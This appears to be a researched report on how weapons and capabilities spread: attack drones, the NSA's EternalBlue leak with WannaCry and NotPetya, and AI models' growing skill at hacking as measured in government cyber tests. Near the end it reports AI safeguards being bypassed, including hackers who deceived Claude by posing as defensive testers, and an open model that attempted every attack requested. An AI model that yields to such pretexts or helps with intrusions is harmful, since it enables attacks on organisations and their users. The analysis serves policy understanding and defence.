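Gilli and Gilli were wrong about Turkey and Iran. Turkey has since sold its Bayraktar TB2 to many countries. Iran's Shahed-136 costs between $20,000 and $50,000 and can fly up to 2,000 kilometres (Horowitz and Kahn, *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, 2026). It is a one-way weapon that flies to a programmed position, so it doesn't need the satellite link that Gilli and Gilli thought most countries lacked. Russia made its own version and said in 2026 that it aimed to produce up to 1,000 a day. The United States also copied it and used the copy against Iran in the war that began in February 2026.

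### What cheap drones do in a large war

Russia and Ukraine have fired millions of one-way drones at each other since 2022. Many are first-person-view drones, which a pilot wearing video goggles steers into a vehicle or a soldier. Some cost a few hundred dollars to build. Short-range attack drones now cause 60% to 70% of casualties on the front lines in Ukraine, according to Horowitz and Kahn in Asia Times (2026). Jamming can cut the radio link, so many Ukrainian drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which limits their range to about 20 kilometres. Ukraine plans to hang anti-drone nets over some 4,000 kilometres of road by the end of 2026.

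Long-range drones can be worth launching even if the defender shoots most of them down. Suppose an attacker sends 100 Shaheds at $35,000 each, or $3.5 million in total. If the defender shoots down 80 of them, a rate that Ukraine has often reached, the attacker has spent $175,000 for each one that gets through. If the defender shoots down 95, that rises to $700,000, still well below the $2 million price of an American Tomahawk cruise missile, though the Tomahawk carries a much bigger warhead. A defender who used one $4 million Patriot missile on each of 80 drones would spend $320 million.

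That comparison overstates the defender's problem in one way, because a Patriot interceptor that saves a power station or a radar may be worth its price. Running out of interceptors is the more serious danger. The manufacturer made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, while the United Arab Emirates alone reported 689 Iranian drones in the first few days of the 2026 war.

Horowitz and Kahn call this combination of accuracy and large numbers "precise mass" and expect it to become a normal part of war. An essay from the Hoover Institution also argues that cheap drones can inflict heavy losses on a stronger army, but that manpower, industry and organisation still decide wars. The war in Ukraine supports both views. A drone can cost a few hundred dollars, but Russia and Ukraine needed factories, skilled pilots and constant redesign to make drones matter on this scale. Gilli and Gilli were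 right that drone warfare takes more than owning drones, but they overestimated how many countries this would exclude.

### Rivalry spread these weapons

The Cold War balance between the superpowers caused the Stinger transfer. The United States wanted to weaken the Soviet army but could not safely fight another nuclear power, so it armed people who were already fighting it. Kroenig's idea that states help their enemies' enemies fits this case better than it fits Khan's nuclear sales. The two superpowers cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, yet both gave portable missiles to their clients. Guerrillas could use these missiles to shoot down a rival's helicopters but could not drag their patron into a nuclear war with them.

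States cooperated more on portable missiles once they were targets themselves. Chechen fighters had shot down Russian helicopters, American helicopters were at risk in Iraq, and the Mombasa attack had shown that any airline could be attacked. Small Arms Survey observed that these events gave common ground to states that rarely cooperated on small arms. Drones have not yet led to similar cooperation. Russia obtained the Shahed drone from Iran, and the United States copied it to keep up, much as Waltz would expect of rivals.

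### Retaliation and the Houthis

Fear of retaliation did little to restrain the Islamic State. A large coalition was already bombing the group and meant to destroy it, so it would have gained almost nothing by not using its drones. It also published videos of its attacks, so its enemies knew who was responsible. An Iran-backed militia did likewise in March 2026, publishing video after it hit a parked American helicopter near Baghdad. Mexican cartels, which have dropped explosives from drones for several years, are mostly fighting rivals and local police, and their members already risk prison or death.

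The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, are a harder case because they govern territory and have something to lose. They began attacking ships in the Red Sea with missiles and drones in late 2023, during the war in Gaza. Most shipping companies kept trading by taking a long and costly detour around Africa, so Axios' *Cheap drones transform global battlefield* (2026) overstates the effect when it credits drones with letting the Houthis bring global shipping "to its knees". In April 2025 an American aircraft carrier turned so sharply to avoid a Houthi attack that a $56 million fighter jet fell overboard, an incident that WIRED's *The US Must Stop Underestimating Drone Warfare* also describes.

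American and British air strikes from January 2024 did not stop the attacks. A heavier American campaign in the spring of 2025 ended that May in a truce. The Houthis agreed not to attack American ships, and the United States promised to stop bombing them in return. In the condition B < (p − q) × C, the truce worked by lowering q, the chance that the Houthis would be punished even if they held back. The truce covered little else, and the Houthis went on firing at Israel, which was bombing them too. In July 2025 they sank two merchant ships that no navy was protecting.

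## EternalBlue: a government hacking tool released to everyone

A hacking tool can be copied for free, while even a cheap attack drone costs a few hundred dollars. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had used to break into Windows computers. Within eleven weeks, North Korea and Russia had each used it in an attack that spread around the world.

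EternalBlue is an exploit, code that uses a software flaw to make a computer do what its owner did not allow. It combined two coding flaws in how older versions of Windows share files over a network, according to CyberScoop's *The leaked NSA hacking tool that will wreak havoc*. An attacker could take control of a vulnerable computer by sending it specially made messages, without needing a password or anyone to click on anything.

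### How the NSA lost control of it

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report, reprinted by the Daily Herald, that relies on unnamed former employees. One of them compared using it to "fishing with dynamite" because it brought in so much intelligence. Early on, it often crashed the target computer, so a senior supervisor had to approve each target. Some officials asked whether the flaw it exploited was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, but the agency kept the flaw secret.

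The Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools in August 2016. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. Harold Martin, a former NSA contractor, had taken home a huge quantity of classified material that included the same tools, but prosecutors never charged him with passing them on. The first release persuaded the Obama administration that the NSA should warn the affected companies, since the tools had already lost much of their value for spying. Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with at least several dozen other exploits, Fortune (2017) reported.

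The Shadow Brokers released working code that even a novice could use. If they had only described the flaw, other hackers would have had to write their own exploit, which takes time and talent.

### Why one flaw endangered so many people

Hospitals, armies and shipping companies all run Windows, so the NSA could not leave the flaw open on foreign computers without also leaving it open on American ones. One former NSA employee said that if a target had noticed the exploit and turned it against the United States, "the entire Department of Defense would ..."

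American officials have a formal process for deciding whether to report a software flaw or keep it secret. They consider factors such as how widely people use the software and how much harm an enemy or a criminal could do with the flaw, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The government says it reports about 90% of the flaws it finds, but the flaws most worth keeping are likely to be the ones that give access to the most computers. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, said that reporting every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament".

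Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* compared the leak to a theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison understates the problem in one respect, because a thief can fire a stolen missile only once, while any number of people could use EternalBlue at the same time.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 North Korean hackers released WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another). It spread using EternalBlue, encrypted the files on each computer and demanded a ransom in bitcoin. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reported more than 200,000 affected computers in at least 100 countries. The White House later put the figures at more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries (MPR News, *U.S. says North Korea 'directly responsible' for 'WannaCry' ransomware attack*, 2017). Tom Bossert, President Trump's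 homeland security adviser, wrote that the attack had "cost billions", a figure too vague to check (Fortune, *White House Says North Korea Is 'Directly Responsible'*, 2017).

The worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service (NHS), and infected 595 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five emergency departments had to send some patients elsewhere. The damage could have been much worse, but on the first evening a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, noticed that WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address and would stop if it got an answer. He registered the address, and the worm stopped locking computers.

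The attackers earned little, because word got out that paying did not unlock the files. Bossert thought this suggested they wanted havoc more than money. Other experts quoted in WHYY's *US short of options to punish North Korea for WannaCry cyberattack* (2017) thought a government short of cash had probably wanted the money, which would mean its hackers carried out the attack badly.

### NotPetya

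Officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, released NotPetya on 27 June 2017. They hid it in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most companies operating in Ukraine used for their taxes. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its makers had not kept track of the decryption codes, so nobody could recover their files by paying. It reached about 200,000 computers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018). The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine (Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018)).

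Much of the rest fell on multinational companies, which the worm infected through their Ukrainian offices. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) collects the losses that eight of them reported.

| Company | Business | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | Medicines and vaccines | $670 million |
| FedEx | Parcel delivery | $400 million |
| Maersk | Shipping | $300 million |
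| Mondelez | Food | $180 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | Household goods | $117 million |
| Nuance | Dictation software for hospitals | $92 million |
| Beiersdorf | Skin care | $43 million |
| WPP | Advertising | $15 million |

These losses add up to about $1.8 billion. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, mostly those who could not easily find another supplier. The total of $9.1 billion is close to the US government's estimate of $10 billion, but this is partly a coincidence, because the study left out Ukrainian and Russian companies, hospitals and government agencies, and so missed most of the damage that ESET described.

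The White House called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, but The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes* puts the losses from two earlier worms, SoBig and MyDoom, higher, at more than $65 billion each. Estimates for those worms are probably even rougher than those for NotPetya, so the ranking isn't very reliable.

### What a patch can and cannot do

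Microsoft's patch protected any computer on which it was installed against every copy of EternalBlue, including copies nobody could have found. Nuclear inspectors have nothing like this. The patch had been available for two months when WannaCry spread and for more than three when NotPetya did, but many owners had not installed it.

NHS Digital, the NHS's technology agency, sent out critical alerts in March and April 2017, but the health department had no formal way to check whether anyone had acted on them. NHS Digital had already inspected cybersecurity at 88 trusts and none had passed, but it could not order them to fix anything. Most of the infected NHS computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so old equipment was only a small part of the problem.

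Many companies reportedly put off updates for fear of breaking other software they depended on. That can be sensible for one company, but each unpatched computer also helps a worm reach the next one. Suppose an infected computer contacts 20 others before somebody cleans it, and the worm can infect only the unpatched ones.

| Share of computers unpatched | New infections caused by each infected computer | New infections in the fifth round, starting from one |
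|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 2 | 32 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 0.3 (the worm dies out) |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a patch can stop a worm without reaching every computer, and why it matters so much how quickly owners install the patch.

NotPetya could infect even patched computers. Once it had infected an unpatched computer, it used another tool, Mimikatz, to find administrators' passwords in the computer's memory, then used them to log in to patched computers on the same network. A company could update nearly all of its computers and still lose them because of one it had missed. The patch also didn't fix other flaws, which hackers, and now AI models, keep finding.

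### How using a tool gives it away

Stuxnet had shown some years earlier that code can spread far beyond its target. The worm's makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, built it to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges by reprogramming the industrial controllers that ran them. They started by infecting ten machines, according to Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Iran Attack Launched From 10 Machines*. By the end of September 2010, Stuxnet had infected more than 100,000 computers, over 60,000 of them in Iran (MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011)).

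Stuxnet did little harm to other computers, because it sabotaged only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment. WannaCry and NotPetya had no such restriction. Stuxnet's makers could limit the damage outside Iran, but they could not stop others from studying it. Iran Times reported that security companies had collected 3,280 samples. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), from the security company Symantec, explained in detail how it worked. In early 2011 the hacking group Anonymous claimed to have obtained a copy from a security company's emails. A copy was of little direct use to anyone without a similar factory to attack, but programmers could learn from its methods.

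NSA tools seem to have reached other hackers even before the Shadow Brokers published them. Hackers linked to the Chinese government were using some of them in 2016 against targets in Europe and Asia, according to CBS News' *Hackers linked to China repurposed NSA's cyberweapons, report says*. One was DoublePulsar, which leaves a hidden way into a computer. Symantec suggested that the hackers had rebuilt the tools from network traffic they captured during an American attack, though they might also have taken them from a poorly secured server (MSSP Alert). If the first explanation is right, the NSA gave a rival access to its tools by using them.

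A bomb's debris reveals only part of its design, but a hacking tool may leave the victim with a usable copy, so a government has good reason to save its best tools for important targets. Waiting is also risky, because somebody else may find and report the flaw a tool exploits before the government has used it.

### Naming the attackers

Investigators identified the attackers fairly quickly. The United States publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, seven months after the attack, and Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan agreed. Britain and the United States blamed Russia's military for NotPetya in February 2018. Some of the evidence is secret, but Microsoft had separately traced WannaCry to hackers working for North Korea. Bossert said at the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017) that analysts had matched the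 tools, servers and habits to earlier North Korean attacks.

Punishing the attackers was harder. Bossert admitted that Trump had already used "just about every lever you can use" against North Korea, short of starving its people. North Korea could expect heavy sanctions over its nuclear weapons whether or not it attacked computers, so in the condition B < (p − q) × C, its q was close to its p. James Lewis, a technology expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, doubted that more sanctions would change North Korea's behaviour and suggested targeting its limited internet access. In 2018 the United States charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, over WannaCry and imposed sanctions on him, but it could not arrest him.

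Russia had more to lose. The White House at first promised only unspecified "international consequences" (Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018)), then imposed sanctions on the GRU in March 2018. In October 2020 American prosecutors announced charges against six GRU officers and accused four of them of writing parts of NotPetya. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so the officers risk arrest mainly if they travel abroad. In 2020 the European Union also imposed sanctions over both attacks.

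The American charges contain good evidence that none of this stopped the GRU. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), in April 2018, weeks after the sanctions, the same unit targeted investigators of a nerve agent poisoning in Britain. In 2019 it attacked Georgian websites and tried to break into the Georgian parliament's network. North Korea also carried on. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025.

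Neither North Korea nor Russia is known to have released another worm as indiscriminate as WannaCry or NotPetya in the years that followed. Fear of punishment may have contributed, but a simpler explanation is that both held back because such attacks also hurt their own interests. WannaCry disrupted Russia's interior ministry and many computers in China, North Korea's main trading partner, and NotPetya infected Rosneft, Russia's state oil company. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye called this kind of restraint entanglement and listed it alongside punishment, good defences and norms as a way to deter cyberattacks.

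Some practices did change. Governments now often jointly blame an attacker, and technology companies help disrupt hackers by closing their accounts. The US government published the rules it uses to decide which software flaws to keep secret, but it still keeps some, about 10% by Bossert's estimate. After NotPetya, customers of the companies it hit became more likely to find new suppliers, which suggests businesses took the risk more seriously.

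### Do states avoid attacks that kill?

Thomas Rid, a political scientist, argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013) that no known cyberattack had yet killed anyone. One explanation is deterrence. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its promise of mutual defence, and a government could justify a military response much more easily if its citizens had died. Bossert, by contrast, said it was not American policy to treat an attack on a company as an attack on the government.

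The same attacker could be deterred from killing but not from causing disruption. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each attack is worth 10 to the attacker and has a 50% chance of being punished. If the punishment for disruption is an indictment, a loss of 4, the expected loss is 2 and the attacker goes ahead. If the punishment for killing is an air strike, a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 500 and the attacker holds back.

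The evidence for such restraint is mixed. In 2017 hackers broke into the safety system that was meant to prevent explosions and toxic gas releases at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The plant shut down before anyone was hurt, and the United States later charged an employee of a Russian defence ministry institute. WannaCry and NotPetya also reached hospitals, where they could easily have killed someone. A Pennsylvania hospital group lost access to critical systems, including those for surgery and heart patients, for about a week because of NotPetya. Researchers led by Saira Ghafur later found no increase in deaths at the NHS hospitals that WannaCry infected, but WannaCry's makers had done nothing to protect those hospitals.

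States that want to kill people also have more reliable weapons. Russia has used missiles and drones against Ukrainian cities, so the small number of deaths from its cyberattacks there is little evidence of restraint. Criminals have less reason than governments to fear a retaliatory air strike. In 2024 a ransomware gang attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals, and one of the hospital trusts later said the disruption had contributed to a patient's death.

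### Eight exploits for sale

The Shadow Brokers gave their tools away, but there is also a market for exploits. In February 2026 a US court sentenced Peter Williams to 87 months in prison for selling eight exploit components to a Russian broker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). Williams, an Australian, worked for his country's electronic spying agency before becoming general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris. Trenchant meant to sell the tools only to the US government and select allies.

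Peter Williams stole eight exploits over three years and sold them to Operation Zero, which claims to resell exploits to customers outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. They valued the sales at up to $4 million and his employer's loss at $35 million. The judge ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, along with a house, watches and jewellery.

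Like A. Q. Khan, Williams was a trusted insider who sold what he had access to. His contracts included payments for follow-on support, so the files alone were probably not enough. Exploits often stop working when the software they attack changes, and the buyer may have needed somebody who understood them. That need for expertise gives some protection against this kind of theft, though people who used EternalBlue needed much less help.

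The threat of prison did not deter Williams, but his sentence may deter other insiders, who, unlike the GRU officers, live where the police can arrest them. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker the day Williams was sentenced (CyberScoop). Neither the sentence nor the sanctions could recover the exploits, which stay usable until the software's makers find and fix the flaws.

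## Claude Mythos and downloadable models: how fast AI capability spreads

EternalBlue exploited a flaw the NSA had already found. An AI model can keep finding new flaws and writing exploits for them, so losing control of such a model could do more damage than losing any single hacking tool. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a model with these abilities, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave access only to selected organisations. By November anyone could download a Chinese model that attacked simulated networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

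### A model that Anthropic held back

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks, Anthropic used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video-processing code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

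On 7 April Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos to 11 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted them to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model, and offered up to $100 million of free use. It expected the head start to be short, writing that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

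The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, 2026). Anthropic stood to gain from making its product sound powerful, and Altman from playing it down. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, which is hard to dismiss as marketing.

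A handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported two weeks later. The group, which included a contractor for Anthropic, guessed the model's online location partly from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. They were still using the model when the story came out, though reportedly not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems.

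David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, so a leak was bound to happen. He also concluded that China must already have gained access, but that is a guess. The forum group had an insider, as Khan's customers and Operation Zero did, so its success is weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects the model itself.

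### Access and possession

The forum users had access to Mythos Preview but did not have its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Users of a hosted model send requests and receive answers, while the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or rents. The developer can record requests and block dangerous ones, and Anthropic could lock the group out once it knew how they were getting in.

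None of this works once somebody has downloaded the weights, because they can run the model in private, copy it and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

A large model is expensive to run, even for someone who has downloaded it. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory, so most users rent time on a company's machines. That company can refuse a customer. But a government or a rich criminal group can buy its own machines, and nobody else will see what it does with the model.

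### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and required the company to block foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

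The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

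The order took effect quickly because one company controlled the models, but it was crude and cut off American customers as well as foreign ones. It could not have removed a downloaded model from anyone's computer. On 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it would release the weights later. The White House's later voluntary framework for reviewing models does not cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

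### The British tests of hacking ability

The lag is how long a capability takes to appear in an open-weight model after it first appears in a closed one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this lag for hacking in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, found the earlier closed models that performed about as well, and counted the months between the release dates.

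The models first attempted 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of encryption. A person with some technical background could solve the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest would typically require more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as two closed models from February, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. It was therefore four months behind the closed models, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind them.

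The second test was a 32-step attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models even when it was new. So V4-Pro's lag on this test was longer than the "4 to 7 months" AISI gives as its overall result.

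AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag had shortened. AISI trusts the network result less than the result from the 70 tasks, because it has only a few such networks and a model may stall because it is bad at planning rather than hacking. The simulated network also has no defenders, and the attacker faces no penalty for setting off an alarm.

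### Kimi K3 and its successor

Shortly after Moonshot released Kimi K3, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers The Last Ones and a test called ExploitBench. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets, from causing a crash to taking full control. The table includes some scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

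| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited to take full control, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3's average score was nearly half that of the American models, but unlike them it never took full control, which is the result an attacker most wants. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to see what they could do, so an ordinary customer would have got less out of those models.

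Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. That lower rate could still be enough for someone attacking many badly defended companies. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, the failed attempts might alert someone.

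Moonshot launched an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights on 4 November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new simulated networks with better defences. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details.

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
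|---|---|---|
| Small company with antivirus software, attacker starts inside | 3 successes in 10 | 2 in 10 |
| The same kind of company with tighter security, attacker starts outside | 1 in 10 | 0 in 10 |
| Well-secured network with no known weakness | 0 in 12 | 0 in 12 |

The test used so few attempts that it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two models. But Mythos 5 was one of the best closed models in June, so a lag of about four and a half months until K3.1 Pro's launch is within the range AISI found in July.

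### Why the estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines several hacking tests into one index. Lee and Barry (2026) used it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* to compare open and closed models in October. Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview had scored 165, and the best closed models of October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some scores come from only a few tests.

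Estimates of the lag in general ability are mostly shorter. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used a broader Epoch index and averaged the lag over the first five months of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

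| Date of estimate | Ability | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 70 separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Attack on one simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking, several tests combined | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Attacks on three simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 months |
| May 2026 | General | The best at each date | 4 months on average |
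| December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Some of the disagreement arises because researchers measure the lag up to different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and by 3 December it was 93 days behind only because 29 more days had passed. Suppose a company releases an open model every six months, and each is two months behind on release. The lag grows from two months to eight before the next release and averages five, but a researcher who measures only on release days will report two. AISI measures the time between release dates. The Epoch estimate seems to use October as its end point, when GLM-5.3 had already been out for more than a month, so AISI's method would have given a lower figure.

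The result also depends on which closed models count. Raschka includes only publicly available ones and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, so his method leaves it out. His 93-day figure is reasonable for a customer choosing between products, but it probably understates how long the ability had existed.

The lag also seems to be longer for hacking than for general ability, and longer for a complete attack than for separate tasks. Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, suggests in his newsletter *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong but generalise less well. He suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to do well on popular tests. Clark is not neutral, because Anthropic competes with Moonshot, but AISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit his explanation.

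The risk can grow even if the lag stays steady. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, and warned in July that its estimate couldn't predict whether open models would match them. By December one had, after about the usual delay, and the hacking ability that was freely available was much greater than it had been a year before.

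### How the ability travels

When a developer publishes its method, others don't have to work it out themselves. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that a model could learn to reason through hard problems step by step, but kept the details secret. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with similar ability, along with its weights and a paper on how the company had trained it. Raschka puts the lag at 130 days. DeepSeek had to work out the method itself, though like the three physicists at Livermore it knew beforehand that the problem could be solved. Later companies could learn the method from DeepSeek's paper.

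Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company needs only ordinary access to the stronger model to do this. It asks that model a large number of questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The weaker model gains some of the stronger model's ability, even though the weights never leave the developer's computers. If the developer later closes the company's account, that stops further copying but doesn't remove what the weaker model has already learned.

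The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out around 9 June. It was on sale for three days before the export controls, and for about two weeks between its return and Kimi K3's release. That is a short time to collect answers and train on them, though it may be enough for the last stage of training. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models.

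The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so much better at general work than at writing exploits. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so training data made from Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. If this explanation is right, safeguards on a closed model also slow the spread of hacking ability to open ones. But Moonshot AI removed most of the weakness with three months of further reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with far more of this training.

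Other developers can also build on published weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro did not require a new base model, so another group with enough computing power could have tried to improve the published Kimi K3 in the same way. That would still be expensive, but much cheaper than training a model with trillions of parameters from scratch.

Falling prices give the ability to people who could not afford it before. A full run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro was also the weakest of the four in that attack, so its low price partly reflects lower capability. On tasks that V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4-Pro cost 28 cents and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best models from at most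 a year earlier.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to make its open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less useful to hackers. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of this frank and unusual for a product launch. Moonshot's own test measures how often a model can exploit real software flaws.

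| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a competing open model | 85.7% |

Removing examples of attacks doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept more than four fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. If the same is true of Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing examples of attacks could eliminate only part of its hacking ability. To remove the rest, a developer would probably have to release a model that is worse at coding.

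Moonshot's restraint also achieves less while competitors do not share it, because a hacker who finds K3.1 Pro too limited can download DeepSeek's model instead. The removal did not train K3.1 Pro to refuse requests either. AISI's testers used the model as Moonshot supplied it, and it attempted every attack they asked for.

### Attacks with AI, 2025–26

The best-documented cases come from companies that saw customers misuse their hosted models. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. That autumn it reported an espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first large one conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-backed group, which had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and got into a few. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing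 defensive tests for a security company.

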